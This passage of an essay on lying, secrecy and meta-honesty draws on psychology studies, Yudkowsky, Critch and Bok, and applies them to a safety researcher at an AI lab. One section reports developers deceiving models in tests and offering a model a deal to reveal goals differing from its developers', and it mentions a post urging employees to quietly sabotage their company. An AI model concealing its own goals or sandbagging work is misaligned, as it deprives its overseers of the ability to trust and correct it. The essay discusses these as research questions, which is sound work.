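So nobody exposed the lie by working out that the facts about manganese contradicted it. Burglars can also steal evidence of a secret kept by silence. But Hughes was involved only because the cover story needed an owner for the ship, so the lie created another place the secret could leak from.

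The lie was fairly successful from the CIA's point of view. Hughes agreed to it in November 1970, according to Bennett's *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (2024), and it lasted more than four years, long enough for the main operation. But it also made later explanations harder to believe. Bennett describes a 1981 case in which a US appeals court wondered whether the ship's purpose was neither mining nor salvage but "some still-secret third function".

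### Does lying become a habit?

One lie might also lead to others because lying gets easier with practice, even if the first lie doesn't need more lies to support it. To test this idea, Neil Garrett and colleagues, in a study published in 2016, asked 55 people to advise a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters, on how much money was in a jar of pennies. Exaggerating the amount benefited the adviser at the partner's expense in some rounds, both of them in others, and the partner at the adviser's expense in others. Over 60 rounds, the exaggerations grew when the adviser gained from them but not when she lost. The correlation between the round number and the average exaggeration was 0.66 when only the adviser gained and 0.83 when both did. These correlations are high, though averaging over 55 people smooths out most of the individual differences.

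Brain scans of 25 participants showed a weakening response to dishonesty in a region associated with emotion, mostly the amygdala. Larger drops in the response tended to come before larger increases in lying. In a follow-up with another 25 people, exaggerations grew when only the adviser benefited and when both the adviser and the partner did, but they did not clearly grow when only the partner did. That last result may not apply to the researcher, even if she lies for the public good, because her lie would also help her employer.

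Ariely, who worked on that experiment, later looked for a more drastic change. In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) briefly showed 36 students patterns of dots and asked which side had more. An answer of "right" paid ten times as much as "left", whether or not it was correct. By the end, 53% were giving the better-paid answer every time, having started after anywhere from 3 to 89 of the 100 patterns. In a second experiment with 78 students, only 19% ended up doing this, and some of them had cheated from the very first pattern, so no earlier lie could have led to it. In a third, the figure was 45% among people who saw a running total of their earnings and 10% among those who saw a tally of their answers.

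Other experiments have found no such escalation. In *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, Belot and van de Ven (2019) had sellers tell buyers whether a hidden card was green or red, and paid the sellers more if the buyer guessed green. When they cut the reward for lying, the share of sellers with a red card who lied about it fell from 87% to 27%. A second experiment also showed a large drop, and sellers whose reward stayed low throughout lied less over time. The two experiments had 138 and 188 participants. Belot and van de Ven also cite a review of 90 studies in which people privately rolled dice or tossed coins and reported the results for money. The review found no clear trend over repeated decisions.

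Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) also used dice in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*. In their first experiment, 40 participants reported an average roll of 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, where honest reports would average 3.5. This slight fall in lying could have been chance. In their second experiment, with 46 people, they copied one feature of the jar study by paying for a single round picked at random, and again found no increase in lying.

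None of these experiments repeated the jar study exactly. Belot and van de Ven's sellers could only lie or not lie, so their lies couldn't get bigger. The whole field also calls for caution. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that a low proportion would replicate. For the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 25 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment in which people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, and didn't find the effect. We can say at most that some people lie more and more when it pays and nothing draws their attention to the lying.

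These experiments don't show whether lies need supporting lies, because nobody later asked the participants about the previous jar, but they do provide a little evidence about how liars reason. In Reeck and Ariely's third experiment, the constant cheaters were about as good as everyone else at estimating how many patterns really had more dots on the better-paid side. They knew that their answers had been less accurate, and they rated their own behaviour as less ethical. But they expected to feel less ashamed of taking a ream of paper from work.

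Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed an older experiment in which 92 people got chances to cheat, either gradually or all at once near the end. Constant cheating was more common in the gradual group (26% against 7%). This seemed to be partly because people in that group accepted excuses more readily, such as that people shouldn't be held accountable when the dots vanish so fast. Such excuses are a mild version of what Yudkowsky describes in *Dark Side Epistemology*, where people bend the rules to protect what they have done. However, the statistical evidence for the link is weak, and these people were excusing themselves from a moral rule without losing track of the facts.

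A short session of counting dots can't show what years of defending a lie would do to someone. But Yudkowsky's examples are mostly of people who have deceived themselves, and he thinks most people who repeat bad rules of reasoning believe them. The CIA officers behind the mining story, by contrast, were lying deliberately and had to keep the truth clearly in mind to hide it.

### Why a refusal takes less work

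Of the three claims, the evidence best supports the claim that one lie requires more lies to support it, and only for lies about things that many people can partly see. Whether a lie is detected depends mostly on whether anyone is looking. Little evidence shows that deliberate lying damages the liar's grasp of the truth.

Yudkowsky concluded from the entanglement argument that honesty and silence both carry less of this spreading risk than a lie does. He stopped short of saying that honesty is always the best policy, and he thought it was sometimes all right to keep quiet.

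If the researcher says "I don't talk about models we haven't released", she makes no claim about what models exist. A leaked draft, flaw report or product launch can't prove her statement false, so she doesn't need a second statement to protect it. Her colleagues can give the same answer without knowing what she knows. If she lied, they would all have to learn the false story, including new employees, and keep their versions consistent. Lying also seems to take more mental effort. In two of the three experiments by Reis and colleagues, people lied less while trying to remember longer strings of letters.

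The CIA found both methods useful at different times. The mining story took years of research grants, workshops and planted articles. After it collapsed, a CIA lawyer needed only about half an hour to write a reply that neither confirmed nor denied anything about the ship, as he told Radiolab's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2019). The government then spent years defending that reply in court. But the reply couldn't have replaced the mining story in 1974, because the Soviets could see an enormous ship in the middle of the ocean and would probably have looked more closely if its owners had refused to say what it was doing there. The researcher has nothing so conspicuous to explain, and a refusal will serve her well enough if the journalist can't infer the answer from it.

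## What does meta-honesty require?

Refusing to answer doesn't always keep a secret. In *Meta-Honesty* (May 2018), Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who casually asks what you did last night, when you were hiding a man the police want for selling marijuana. If you reply that you can neither confirm nor deny what you did, your friend will realise that you did something unusual. You could avoid this by giving the same reply every time anyone asks about your evenings, but then you could hardly hold a conversation. Yudkowsky thinks that lying to the friend would be fine, and he would also lie to the Gestapo about fugitives. That means he can't promise never to say anything false, so he looked for a promise about honesty that he could keep.

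### The wizard's code

He can't promise to follow the literal-truth rule, "never say what you believe false". He calls it the wizard's code, after Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, in which people know that a wizard may keep the truth to himself but that anything he says is true. Jokes don't break the rule, because it covers only statements that listeners will keep thinking the speaker believes.

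Yudkowsky grew up with this standard and still thinks it does a lot of good. Doubting someone known to follow it means supposing that she broke a serious code, which is harder to believe than that she told an ordinary lie. He also finds that asking whether each sentence is really true helps him notice the half-truths he tells himself.

But Yudkowsky had never recommended the rule to anyone. Someone who feels terrible can keep the rule by answering "How are you?" with "Getting along", but only if she thinks of it in time. Yudkowsky is quick with words, and his living doesn't depend on people who expect small lies. A junior employee has more to lose if she hesitates when her manager asks whether she likes the new plan.

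He had also begun to doubt that other people valued his restraint. The economist Robin Hanson had pointed to seven experiments, with 3,883 participants, on lies told out of kindness. Participants in the speaker's position often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to lie, while those in the listener's position often thought the opposite. Hanson has also argued that people treat their own norms as too obvious to discuss. Two people may each consider themselves very honest and find out only when they quarrel that they meant different things by honesty.

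### Being honest about the exceptions

Meta-honesty requires you to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to be completely honest about when you would lie. If somebody asks, you try to describe those situations accurately, and you never swear that you wouldn't lie in a situation where you would.

Yudkowsky distinguishes object-level questions about what happened, such as "Were you at home last night?", from meta-level questions about when the person answering would lie, such as "Would you ever lie to me about where you had been?" A meta-honest person may tell a few lies in answer to object-level questions, but none in answer to meta-level questions.

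Yudkowsky worried that readers would remember only the part about openness. He warned, in capital letters, that he was not saying people may lie as long as they are honest about when they would. A swindler who admits that he lies to anyone with money is open about his lies, but he isn't meta-honest, because an unusually honest person wouldn't swindle people. Yudkowsky asked anyone who writes about the idea never to leave out the requirement of unusual honesty.

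The openness should make people stricter about lying. Before lying, you ask whether you would be willing to say publicly that even an unusually honest person should lie in such a situation. You should also be able to defend the lie to someone who has never heard of meta-honesty, so "I told you I might lie about this" is not a defence.

Yudkowsky tries this on himself by imagining that someone asks whether he would lie to hide a bank robbery he had committed during a temporary mental breakdown. He would first try technically true statements or a refusal to answer. He might conceal the robbery if his work would otherwise come to nothing, but he would tell people whose dealings with him depended on his stability, and he wouldn't try to keep up the lie once people were asking openly. He adds that this is what he thinks would be right, and that enough pressure can make people break their own ethics.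 A listener would learn much more from this rather unflattering answer than from "I never lie."

### What a listener learns

Suppose you ask a friend where he was last night. Before he answers, you give a probability of 0.80 to his having been at home, 0.15 to the cinema, 0.04 to a private date and 0.01 to his having been hiding a fugitive. He says, "At home." You know from earlier conversations that he would lie about the fugitive but about nothing else on this list. If he had been at the cinema, he would have said so. If he had been on a date, he would have said that he couldn't tell you, though that would have given something away too. This leaves two possibilities, which had a combined probability of 0.81:

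Home: 0.80 / 0.81 = 0.988

Fugitive: 0.01 / 0.81 = 0.012

Before he answered, he was 80 times as likely to have been at home as with the fugitive, and he still is. He would have said "at home" in either case, so his answer doesn't help you tell which is true. You have learned only that he wasn't at the cinema or on a date.

How much you learn depends on how many things he would lie about:

| Where he was | Before he answers | He never lies | He lies only about the fugitive | He lies about the fugitive and the date | He always says "at home" |
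|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.80 |
| Cinema | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Private date | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.04 |
| Fugitive | 0.01 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.01 |

Your friend loses very little credibility by admitting to one rare exception. If he also lied about dates, you would have more reason to doubt him, but you would still learn something from his answer.

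Yudkowsky first thought of calling his proposal the "Bayesian code of honesty" because he thought a listener who knows the speaker's exceptions never gets misleading evidence. He had in mind the unchanged odds of 80 to 1. But if your friend really was hiding a fugitive, his answer still made you much more confident of something false, because it ruled out the cinema and the date. Yudkowsky agrees that this is deception, but his reason is that even someone who has discussed the code at length won't think of every exception each time she hears an answer.

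Such a lie will fail against a detective who knows about the exception and thinks the speaker is equally likely to have been at home or with the fugitive. Hearing "At home" won't change the detective's estimate. So once people know about an exception, the lie works mainly on those who weren't already suspicious.

### Asking without prying

The detective might try a meta-level question instead: "Would you lie to me about hiding a fugitive?" If honest people had to answer this directly, he could use their answers to help him search their houses. Yudkowsky therefore says nobody should use meta-level questions to find out facts.

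The person answering also has to protect herself, whether or not she has anything to hide. If she were cautious only when hiding something, her caution would reveal it. LessWrong users call a refusal to confirm or deny "glomarization", after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. Yudkowsky recommends glomarizing consistently whenever a meta-level question comes too close to the facts. The person answering can say that the question sounds too object-level and offer to answer a more abstract one. He also suggests that she occasionally pick a random number and, if it is zero, act evasively for no reason.

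If the questioner still makes her uneasy, she can end the meta-honest part of the conversation by saying that she "irrevocably" worries about where the conversation is going. The questioner must then stop pressing her, and if he doesn't, she may lie. She should use this phrase even when she has nothing to hide, if someone in her position who did have something to hide would feel cornered. Until she has used it, she may not lie about when she would lie, however much pressure she feels. Otherwise listeners would always have to wonder whether she had silently decided that the rules no longer applied.

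Yudkowsky illustrates this with characters from his own Harry Potter fan fiction. Dumbledore suspects Harry of helping with a prison breakout and asks whether he would lie about having robbed a bank. Harry asks whether Dumbledore wants to find out if they can trust each other or suspects him of something. Dumbledore admits he is concerned, so Harry keeps his answers general. He says he would rob a bank only in an extreme situation, and would then lie about it too. He would also lie to protect a fugitive he believed innocent, but not to hide that he had stolen sweets from the kitchen. Dumbledore then says they are no longer being meta-honest, "only honest", and asks outright about the breakout. Harry answers that he has to consistently neither confirm nor deny it.

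Harry has kept to the code and hasn't said whether he was involved. But even abstract answers reveal something about the speaker's values. Dumbledore now knows that Harry would hide a fugitive he thought was being hunted unjustly, which is useful to someone investigating an escape.

### The researcher and the evaluator

Under meta-honesty, the researcher may not tell the journalist that her lab has no model capable of breaking into networks. Yudkowsky thinks an honest person needn't lie about whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons, because she can follow a policy of never saying which submarines do, and people will understand. The researcher can likewise follow a policy of never saying what her lab's unreleased models can do.

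The code might be more useful to her when an outside evaluator comes to check the lab's safety tests. Suppose he begins by asking when she would lie to him. They would both gain from an accurate answer, so this is the kind of conversation Yudkowsky had in mind. She replies that she would never give him a false test result, whatever her managers wanted. If a contract or a security risk prevented her from telling him something, she would say that she couldn't discuss it. But she would lie about where a colleague lived if she thought somebody meant to hurt that colleague.

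The evaluator asks what she would do if her managers told her to bury a bad result. She says she would decline to discuss the result but wouldn't invent a good one. She can answer this because every lab has managers, and she would say the same whether or not hers had done it. Then he asks whether she would decline to discuss last month's network tests, which uses a question about her honesty to find out what happened last month. She says that this is too close to the object level and offers to talk about how she handles test results in general. If he keeps asking about particular tests, she can say that she "irrevocably worries", and he should then drop the subject. He can still ask her directly what last month's tests found, though she may decline to tell him.

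If all goes well, he comes away knowing how to interpret what she tells him. When she says the model failed every network test, he can believe her unless she has made a mistake or broken her word. When she says she can't discuss something, he knows she may be holding back bad news. But she can vouch only for her own honesty. If a manager gave her false figures, she would pass them on in good faith.

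### Four years of practice

The fullest account of living by the code is *Reflections on 4 years of meta honesty*, posted on LessWrong in November 2025. The writer had tried to follow the code strictly for a little over four years and thought the biggest benefit was becoming more honest. Before, they had made up excuses for being late, pretended to have heard of things and paid insincere compliments. Watching for lies helped them break most of these habits. They also noticed that they had lied to their partner about whether they had seen a TV show, and traced this to a childhood embarrassment about their taste.

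The policy had little effect on other people. On about four occasions, somebody clearly took this person's statement more seriously because of it. Friends also trusted this person with secrets and large sums of money, but only because that trust had been earned in ordinary ways. This person would have paid less than a thousand dollars for all the benefits of the policy they knew of. Other people usually doubted whether this person was competent or well informed, and honesty doesn't help with those doubts.

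Hardly anyone asked them when they would lie. Those who did were mostly playing a game, asking, for example, whether they would admit to a murder. They could remember one serious question. They had just said they were confident that some acquaintances had no part in other people's bad behaviour, and the listener asked whether they would lie about that. Yudkowsky's rules discourage meta-level questions about the fact in dispute, but the answer is what most people would naturally want to know.

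In a comment, another LessWrong user says they have aimed at meta-honesty since 2018, though less scrupulously, and that it takes little effort because the questions never come up. When something matters, this user sometimes asks people to swear that it is true, on their honour as someone who wants others to be able to believe them. Some do, and others say they have a policy of not giving in to that sort of question. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's original post wrote that it had affected how they thought about the integrity of the team that runs LessWrong.

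These reports come from people who already liked the idea, and nobody checked them against the views of friends or colleagues. They are still a better guide than the theory to how often the rules come into play. Most of the benefit seems to have come from people questioning themselves, which doesn't require anyone else to know the code. The person who practiced meta-honesty for four years wouldn't recommend it to most people, and thinks writing down each day's lies would probably work better.

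### An excuse to lie

Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that people may take a rule less seriously once they hear that it has exceptions. He recalls a novel by John M. Ford in which a mentor teaches his pupil never to kill. When the pupil does, the mentor says he had only hoped to make the pupil hesitate. Yudkowsky suspects many moral rules work like this, with people calling them absolute and keeping quiet about the exceptions. He thinks "don't lie" is more dangerous to tamper with than "don't kill", because most people already make exceptions to it.

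His fear that people would drop the demanding part was reasonable. LessWrong's short definition of *Meta-Honesty*, last edited in April 2020, describes it as the attempt to be honest about when one will not be honest, but leaves out the requirement to be unusually honest. Someone who learned the idea from this entry could think the swindler qualifies.

Yudkowsky's post also came up in a dispute about AI companies. *OpenAI employees: Now is the time to stop doing good work* (2026) argued that staff who objected to the company's direction needn't resign but should stop working well. In the comments, a link to Yudkowsky's post follows the question "Sometimes dishonesty is the right thing?" One comment says, as meta-honesty would require, that anyone proposing this should explain why honesty is so important and why this case is an exception. It adds that if people sabotaged every company they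 thought unethical, society would work very badly.

A defender can correctly say that anyone who uses meta-honesty as an excuse has broken its main requirement, but that doesn't stop people from doing it. Evidence that people lie less after adopting the code would count for more. The four-year practitioner did lie less, but that is one person who took the code very seriously.

### Too subtle to share

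Yudkowsky also worried that the idea was too complicated to become a norm. He was sure it was too subtle for Twitter and thought it might be too subtle for LessWrong. Ben Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, agreed. He and his friends had to go back to the essay several times before they understood it. On first reading, he thought it allowed people to lie as long as they were open about it, and the warning in capitals helped correct him.

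Pace expected many people to learn the word "meta-honesty" without learning the rules. He imagines someone accused of lying who says that he is meta-honest. The accuser asks whether he would lie in a similar situation, and he replies that he doesn't think he has to say. The accuser protests that answering such questions is the whole point of meta-honesty. The accused man answers that he should refuse if a question gets too object-level. Neither can quite say what "object-level" means, and the accuser decides that the man is being evasive where evasion is never allowed. This confusion does more harm than it would with most ideas, because it leads one person to think that the other has broken a serious promise.

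Pace's solution is to let anyone invited to talk under the norms of meta-honesty ask to drop the word, so that both people have to spell out what they are promising. In his example of a conversation that goes well, one person says a question is awfully specific, the other offers a more general case, and they adjust it until both are comfortable. They follow Yudkowsky's procedure without having to read his essay. Pace valued the essay as a step towards understanding honesty and hoped people would find simpler ways to explain it, but he didn't think a community could yet use it to settle disputes. The LessWrong definition, written a few months after his review, suggests he was right.

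### Lying about when you would lie

Yudkowsky would not lie about when he would lie, even if saving a life justifies lying to a Gestapo officer about who is in the attic. He argues that a life would depend on this further lie only if the officer had read the essay, asked exactly the wrong question, shot people who declined to answer it and believed people who lied. He expects that nobody will ever meet such an officer, and he is willing to give up the tiny chance of needing this lie so that people can rely on what he says about his honesty.

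Yudkowsky imagines a Nazi officer asking whether he would lie about having Jews in his attic. Yudkowsky answers that if he were hiding Hitler from assassins, he would lie to the assassins. The officer has the attic searched, then says he would have sent twice as many men if Yudkowsky had sworn never to lie about such a thing, because a loyal Nazi who knew the meta-honesty code would have avoided the question. That lie would have made things worse, but only because Yudkowsky made the officer know the code. A more ordinary officer might have believed it. Yudkowsky's honesty would not have made people hiding in the attic any safer either.

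His argument is stronger in AI safety, where the stakes are often very high and nobody is threatening the speaker with violence. A researcher who would lie to save the world is hardest to believe when she warns of a catastrophe. If she would also lie about when she makes exceptions to honesty, she couldn't reassure anyone by promising that she never exaggerates. She also has little need for such a lie, because she can decline to answer.

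### When others don't know the code

A listener who has never heard of meta-honesty can't work out from the answer "at home" which possibilities are still open. Yudkowsky allows for this by requiring every lie to be defensible to such a person. The listener still benefits from dealing with someone unusually honest, but gains nothing more from the openness about exceptions unless they ask. The four-year practitioner had hoped the code would help with people who were naturally wary of them, but never found it very useful outside their own circle in the San Francisco Bay Area, perhaps because they hadn't built a reputation elsewhere. Safety workers will often need to persuade regulators, journalists and competitors outside that circle.

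Breaches are also hard to detect. If the researcher promises that she would never lie about a test result that embarrassed her managers, nobody can catch her breaking the promise until there is such a result, she lies about it and the lie comes out. Even then, she may have been sincere when she made the promise and wrong about how she would behave. The four-year practitioner thought they had never broken the code but wasn't certain. They sometimes asked friends whether they had ever said they wouldn't lie about some subject, and found that their memory grew less clear the more they went over it. To be safe, they gave vaguer answers about when they would lie, which made the policy less useful.

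Yudkowsky wants severe social penalties for people who go through the procedure and lie anyway. Such penalties can deter only people who expect to be caught. Writing the exceptions down would help, since it would at least prevent arguments about what the person had promised.

### Critch's stricter rule

Most of these difficulties come from allowing lies at all, and some people say they manage without lying. In *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, a post by Messinger and Critch, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch writes that he has not told a lie since 2008. Instead, he keeps some things private and tells people what kinds of things those are, so that they don't draw the wrong conclusion from his silence. He believes lying is worse than privacy, though he notes that some people believe the opposite.

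Critch therefore follows the rule that Yudkowsky felt unable to promise to follow. He finds it "surprisingly workable" with practice, though he recommends giving up lying entirely only to people who are up to the challenge. His experience is evidence that at least one person can live this way, but it doesn't show how well someone slower with words would manage, or what he would do if he were hiding a fugitive in his attic. His co-author Chana Messinger is less confident, and guesses that refusing to confirm or deny is sometimes not enough, and that people who concentrate too hard on their integrity may reveal that they have a secret unless they are extremely skilled.

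The two approaches differ most over secrets whose existence is also secret, because refusing to answer would reveal that there is something to find. A meta-honest person may lie to protect a few of these, but Critch wouldn't. For most of what AI safety workers keep secret, such as software flaws, security details and unreleased models, outsiders already know that such secrets exist, so a researcher following either approach would decline to answer. Neither approach prevents her from misleading people with true statements. Zack Davis complained in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019) that a better rule about lying achieves little because so much deception doesn't involve lies.

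### Telling AI systems when people will lie to them

The closest thing to meta-honesty in AI safety research concerns how people talk to AI models. Developers routinely lie to their models in tests, for example by making a model believe it has a chance to seize power. If a model later turned out to have goals of its own, its developers might want to offer it something in return for admitting this, but the model would have good reason to suspect another test.

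Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, proposes that developers decide and announce when they will be honest with their models. For example, they could choose a particular string of characters and always tell the truth when it is present. They could still lie in tests without the string, but they would promise never to deceive a model about which string marks an honest message.

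Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this into a sample policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA. One option it considers is a rule never to lie explicitly about the honesty policy. This is the same promise that Yudkowsky wanted people to make to one another, though the paper doesn't use the word "meta-honesty". It leaves out the requirement to be unusually honest the rest of the time, because the company would still deceive its models in many experiments.

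Forethought expects that a model would have more reason to believe what it learned about the policy if it saw the company follow this rule. But it is unclear what counts as a statement about the policy. "I promise on behalf of MAGMA" and "I'm a very honest person" might both count. The four-year practitioner had the same trouble classifying "You're the best. I mean it." The first sentence is a harmless exaggeration, but the second sounds like a claim about whether the first is true. The rule would also stop researchers from testing how a model reacts to lies about honesty policies, and the company might struggle to prevent customers from telling such lies in its name.

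A company can make its breaches easier to detect than a person can. Under the draft, MAGMA would publish the policy, log every authorised use of the markers that signal an honest message, report each quarter on whether it had kept to the rules, and protect whistleblowers. These measures still depend on the company to keep accurate logs. Forethought describes the draft as a rough note written after a few days of thinking.

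Finnveden goes further in one respect than Yudkowsky, who thinks a lie is still deception even if the listener knows in general when the speaker would lie. Finnveden suggests that developers could tell a model that some of what it has read about dangerous subjects is false, without saying which parts, and he would then no longer call the false material deception. The cases differ a little, because a model that has just received such a warning probably has it in mind, while a friend asking about your evening probably isn't thinking about when you would lie.

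Researchers have already made at least one such offer. Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal for revealing that its goals differed from its developers' goals, and Finnveden thinks the researchers set a good precedent by keeping their main promises. But the instructions given to Claude also contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. Finnveden would have liked them to include a notice that some of what Claude had read might be inaccurate, but that the researchers would keep these particular promises.

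## Is keeping a secret morally different from deceiving?

Yudkowsky and Critch disagree about whether the researcher may ever lie, but both would let her refuse to discuss her lab's unreleased models. They assume that leaving someone ignorant is usually better than giving him a false belief. This isn't obvious, because whether she lies to the journalist or refuses to answer, he hangs up without knowing that the model can break into networks, and he can't warn his readers.

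### What the journalist can still do

The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote a book about each practice, *Lying* (1978) and *Secrets* (1983), and judged them differently. She thought every lie needs a justification because lies, like violence, can make people act against their will. A liar can affect what people want, what options they think they have and how they expect each option to turn out. Bok didn't think every secret needs a justification, because people need some control over what others know about their identity, plans, actions and property. Without it, they would have little freedom to think and act for themselves.

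Suppose the journalist is deciding whether to spend the next month on the story. If the researcher falsely says that the lab has no such model, he will drop the story and think he decided this on the evidence, when she decided it for him. If she says that she doesn't talk about unreleased models, she makes his work harder but doesn't mislead him. He can still call a former employee, ask an outside evaluator, or report that the lab wouldn't comment.

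The philosopher Thomas Carson drew a similar line in *Lying and Deception* (2010). A shopkeeper who doesn't tell customers what she paid for her goods is withholding information, but not deceiving them about her costs. According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, behavioural scientists commonly apply a similar rule to their experiments, counting it as deception when they actively misinform participants but not when they leave something out.

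Ordinary moral judgement also favours silence. *Children, as well as adults, are more lenient towards 'lies of omission'* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that Hayashi Hajimu and colleagues at Kobe University asked children and adults about four scenarios. Both groups judged liars more leniently if they had said nothing than if they had spoken a falsehood. But people may be lenient towards silence partly because it suits them. The four experiments in *Legitimate lies* (2016) included an online game of heads or tails in which participants could lie to win money. Participants were more willing to withhold the truth for their own benefit than to state a falsehood. In the experiment described in *Deceptive Communication*, people preferred evasion to a direct lie when their interests conflicted with their listener's, especially if they could tell part of the truth. They were trying to deceive, and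 evasion was a more comfortable way to do it. So people's greater comfort with silence is weak evidence that it is better for the listener.

### When silence works like a lie

Carson thought that withholding information can amount to deception when the listener clearly expects to be told. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money and doesn't mention it. She has said nothing false, but the client hired her to find such exemptions, so he takes her silence to mean that there aren't any.

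The same thing could happen at the lab. Suppose the researcher emails an outside evaluator each Friday if the model failed a safety test that week, and otherwise sends nothing. The model fails a test about one week in five. On a Friday with no email, the evaluator's estimate of the chance of a failure should fall from 20% to zero, provided he trusts her to follow the arrangement. If the model did fail and she keeps quiet so that he won't find out, she has given him a false belief, just as she would have by writing "all clear".

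People who rely on someone to tell them things usually stop looking for themselves. The client doesn't read the tax code, and the evaluator doesn't call every Friday to check that a missing email really means good news. This weakens the main argument for withholding, which was that the listener remains free to ask, doubt or look elsewhere. The researcher's silence leaves somebody less free to do these things the more he trusts her to keep him informed.

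Silence can also be wrong when it deceives nobody. Suppose a man knows that the village well is poisoned, and tells a family moving in next door that he would rather not discuss the well. He hasn't given them a false belief, and might even have made them suspicious. But he should have warned them, and if they drink the water, few people would think much better of him for not having lied. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that someone who knows a colleague is sexually harassing students and doesn't report it shares responsibility for the harassment. The students may never have asked that person anything.

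A person who takes pride in never lying may check that each thing she says is true and that she isn't trying to create a false belief, but she could easily fail to ask whether somebody needed her to tell them something.

### What listeners would rather have

Speakers also tend to underestimate how much their silence harms the listener. *The Surprising Costs of Silence*, by the psychologist Emma Levine and her colleagues, reports seven experiments on this, which led Yudkowsky to wonder whether anyone else valued his restraint. Levine described the medical version in Hidden Brain's *When It's Okay to Lie*. When a patient's prognosis is poor but uncertain, the doctor can explain the prognosis and the uncertainty, say nothing until more is known, or make the outlook sound better than it is. Physicians and patients agreed that the full explanation was the most ethical choice, but physicians thought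 saying nothing was more acceptable than giving false hope, while patients thought false hope was more acceptable.

Levine's explanation is that speakers think about the guilt they would feel if they lied, and doctors perhaps about being sued, while listeners think about whether they are being helped. "False hope at least provides hope," she told Chicago Booth, and in an interview with Chicago magazine she called saying nothing "the biggest mistake" because it provides neither information nor comfort. But the paper reports only a tendency, so some speakers and some listeners must have disagreed with the rest of their group.

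These lies were kind to the listener, which most lies told to protect safety secrets would be only incidentally. In Levine's other studies, about 75% of participants justified deception by appealing to unnecessary harm, meaning that the truth would hurt the listener and he couldn't learn from it or do anything about it. One woman said that if somebody close to her had died in pain, she would want to hear that the death was peaceful. The journalist, by contrast, could do a great deal with the truth, which is why the lab doesn't want him to have it. Lying to him would benefit other people, and probably the lab, but not him.

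Listeners are also much less grateful for a lie when the speaker has only guessed that it will help them, as when an official plays down a danger because the public might panic. *Paternalistic lies*, which reports seven studies with 2,260 participants, found that people penalised such lies even when the lies got them the outcome they preferred. They thought the liar was less well-intentioned, had violated their autonomy and had misjudged what they wanted. Telling them about the liar's good intentions only partly reduced these negative reactions.

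Levine says that someone who learns you lied to spare him pain may trust you more to look after him, but will trust your words less. Patients want to trust a doctor in both ways, but a regulator reading a safety report needs to be able to believe the figures and has little use for the author's kindness.

So the experiments suggest that the researcher should be less satisfied with silence, though they don't give her a reason to lie. When Levine was 40 weeks pregnant, an ultrasound technician stopped at one spot on the scan, said nothing for a while, and then told her that the doctor would speak to her later. Levine was terrified. She thinks the technician could have said that a kidney didn't look as expected and that the doctor would be able to interpret it. Levine would then have known what sort of problem it was, and the diagnosis would still have been left to the doctor. When the researcher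 refuses to answer a question, she can similarly say what kind of thing she won't discuss, why, and when or from whom the listener might learn more.

Levine's example from the Covid pandemic shows how this could work with the public. Early in 2020, US health officials said ordinary people didn't need masks. She says the officials were worried about a shortage, and that reversing the advice weeks later damaged trust. They could have said that masks worked but health workers needed the best ones first. That would have reassured people less at the time but given them more reason to believe the next announcement.

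### Deciding in public what to keep secret

It is harder to tell everyone that there is a secret when the listener is the public. The political scientist Dennis Thompson took up this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some government policies work only if they are secret, but citizens can't hold officials to account for things they can't see. Thompson argued that officials may keep particular secrets if citizens and their representatives have been able to discuss openly what kinds of thing should be secret and why. This arrangement, in which the rule for keeping secrets is public but the secrets are not, is sometimes called second-order publicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's test of publicity also allows it, because the test applies to the principle behind an action and not to the action itself.

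Pozen's example is the US rules for classifying documents, which the president publishes in an executive order. The rules reveal little about any particular document, but people can object to them, campaign to change them, or argue that an official has broken them. People can't do any of this about a secret if they don't know of any rule that covers it.

But a public rule may be too general to warn anyone. During the Second World War, the US government carried out radiation experiments on people. Americans knew that their country was at war and would keep military plans secret, so in one sense they had been told. Pozen thinks the experiments were still a deep secret because hardly anyone would have guessed that military secrecy covered them. He has the same difficulty with the atomic bomb, which almost nobody expected even though everybody expected the government to develop weapons. Whether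 people knew there was a secret depends on how broadly one describes it, and Pozen offers no general way to choose the description.

Messinger and Critch offer a practical test for this, the onion test. A person or an organisation passes if each layer hides what is inside without misleading people about it. In their example, someone tells acquaintances that he usually keeps his health private, and later tells a friend that he has gout and diabetes. The friend has learned something new, but of a kind he had reason to expect. An organisation fails the test, as the one behind the radiation experiments would, if people who move further into it are shocked by the type of thing it was hiding, because it gave outsiders the wrong impression.

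Hidden secrets are also harder to justify than known ones because, to hide a secret's existence, its keepers have to exclude most of the people who might tell them they are making a mistake. Pozen imagines that the CIA is planning to assassinate a foreign prime minister and that only its leaders and a few people in the White House know. They have similar training and aims, so perhaps nobody will object to the plan. If lawyers at the Justice Department learn of it, they will probably point out that it is illegal and try to stop it.

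Pozen would still let governments keep some secrets. According to the National Security Archive's (2010) summary of his remedies, he wants officials to disclose secret activities in general terms where they can, and let other agencies and branches of government oversee them. The Archive, which campaigns for freedom of information, found it "very troubling" that this would still leave so much hidden. Its concern is reasonable, because a secret that people know exists can conceal something just as bad as one they don't know about, even though outsiders have a better chance of finding out what it is.

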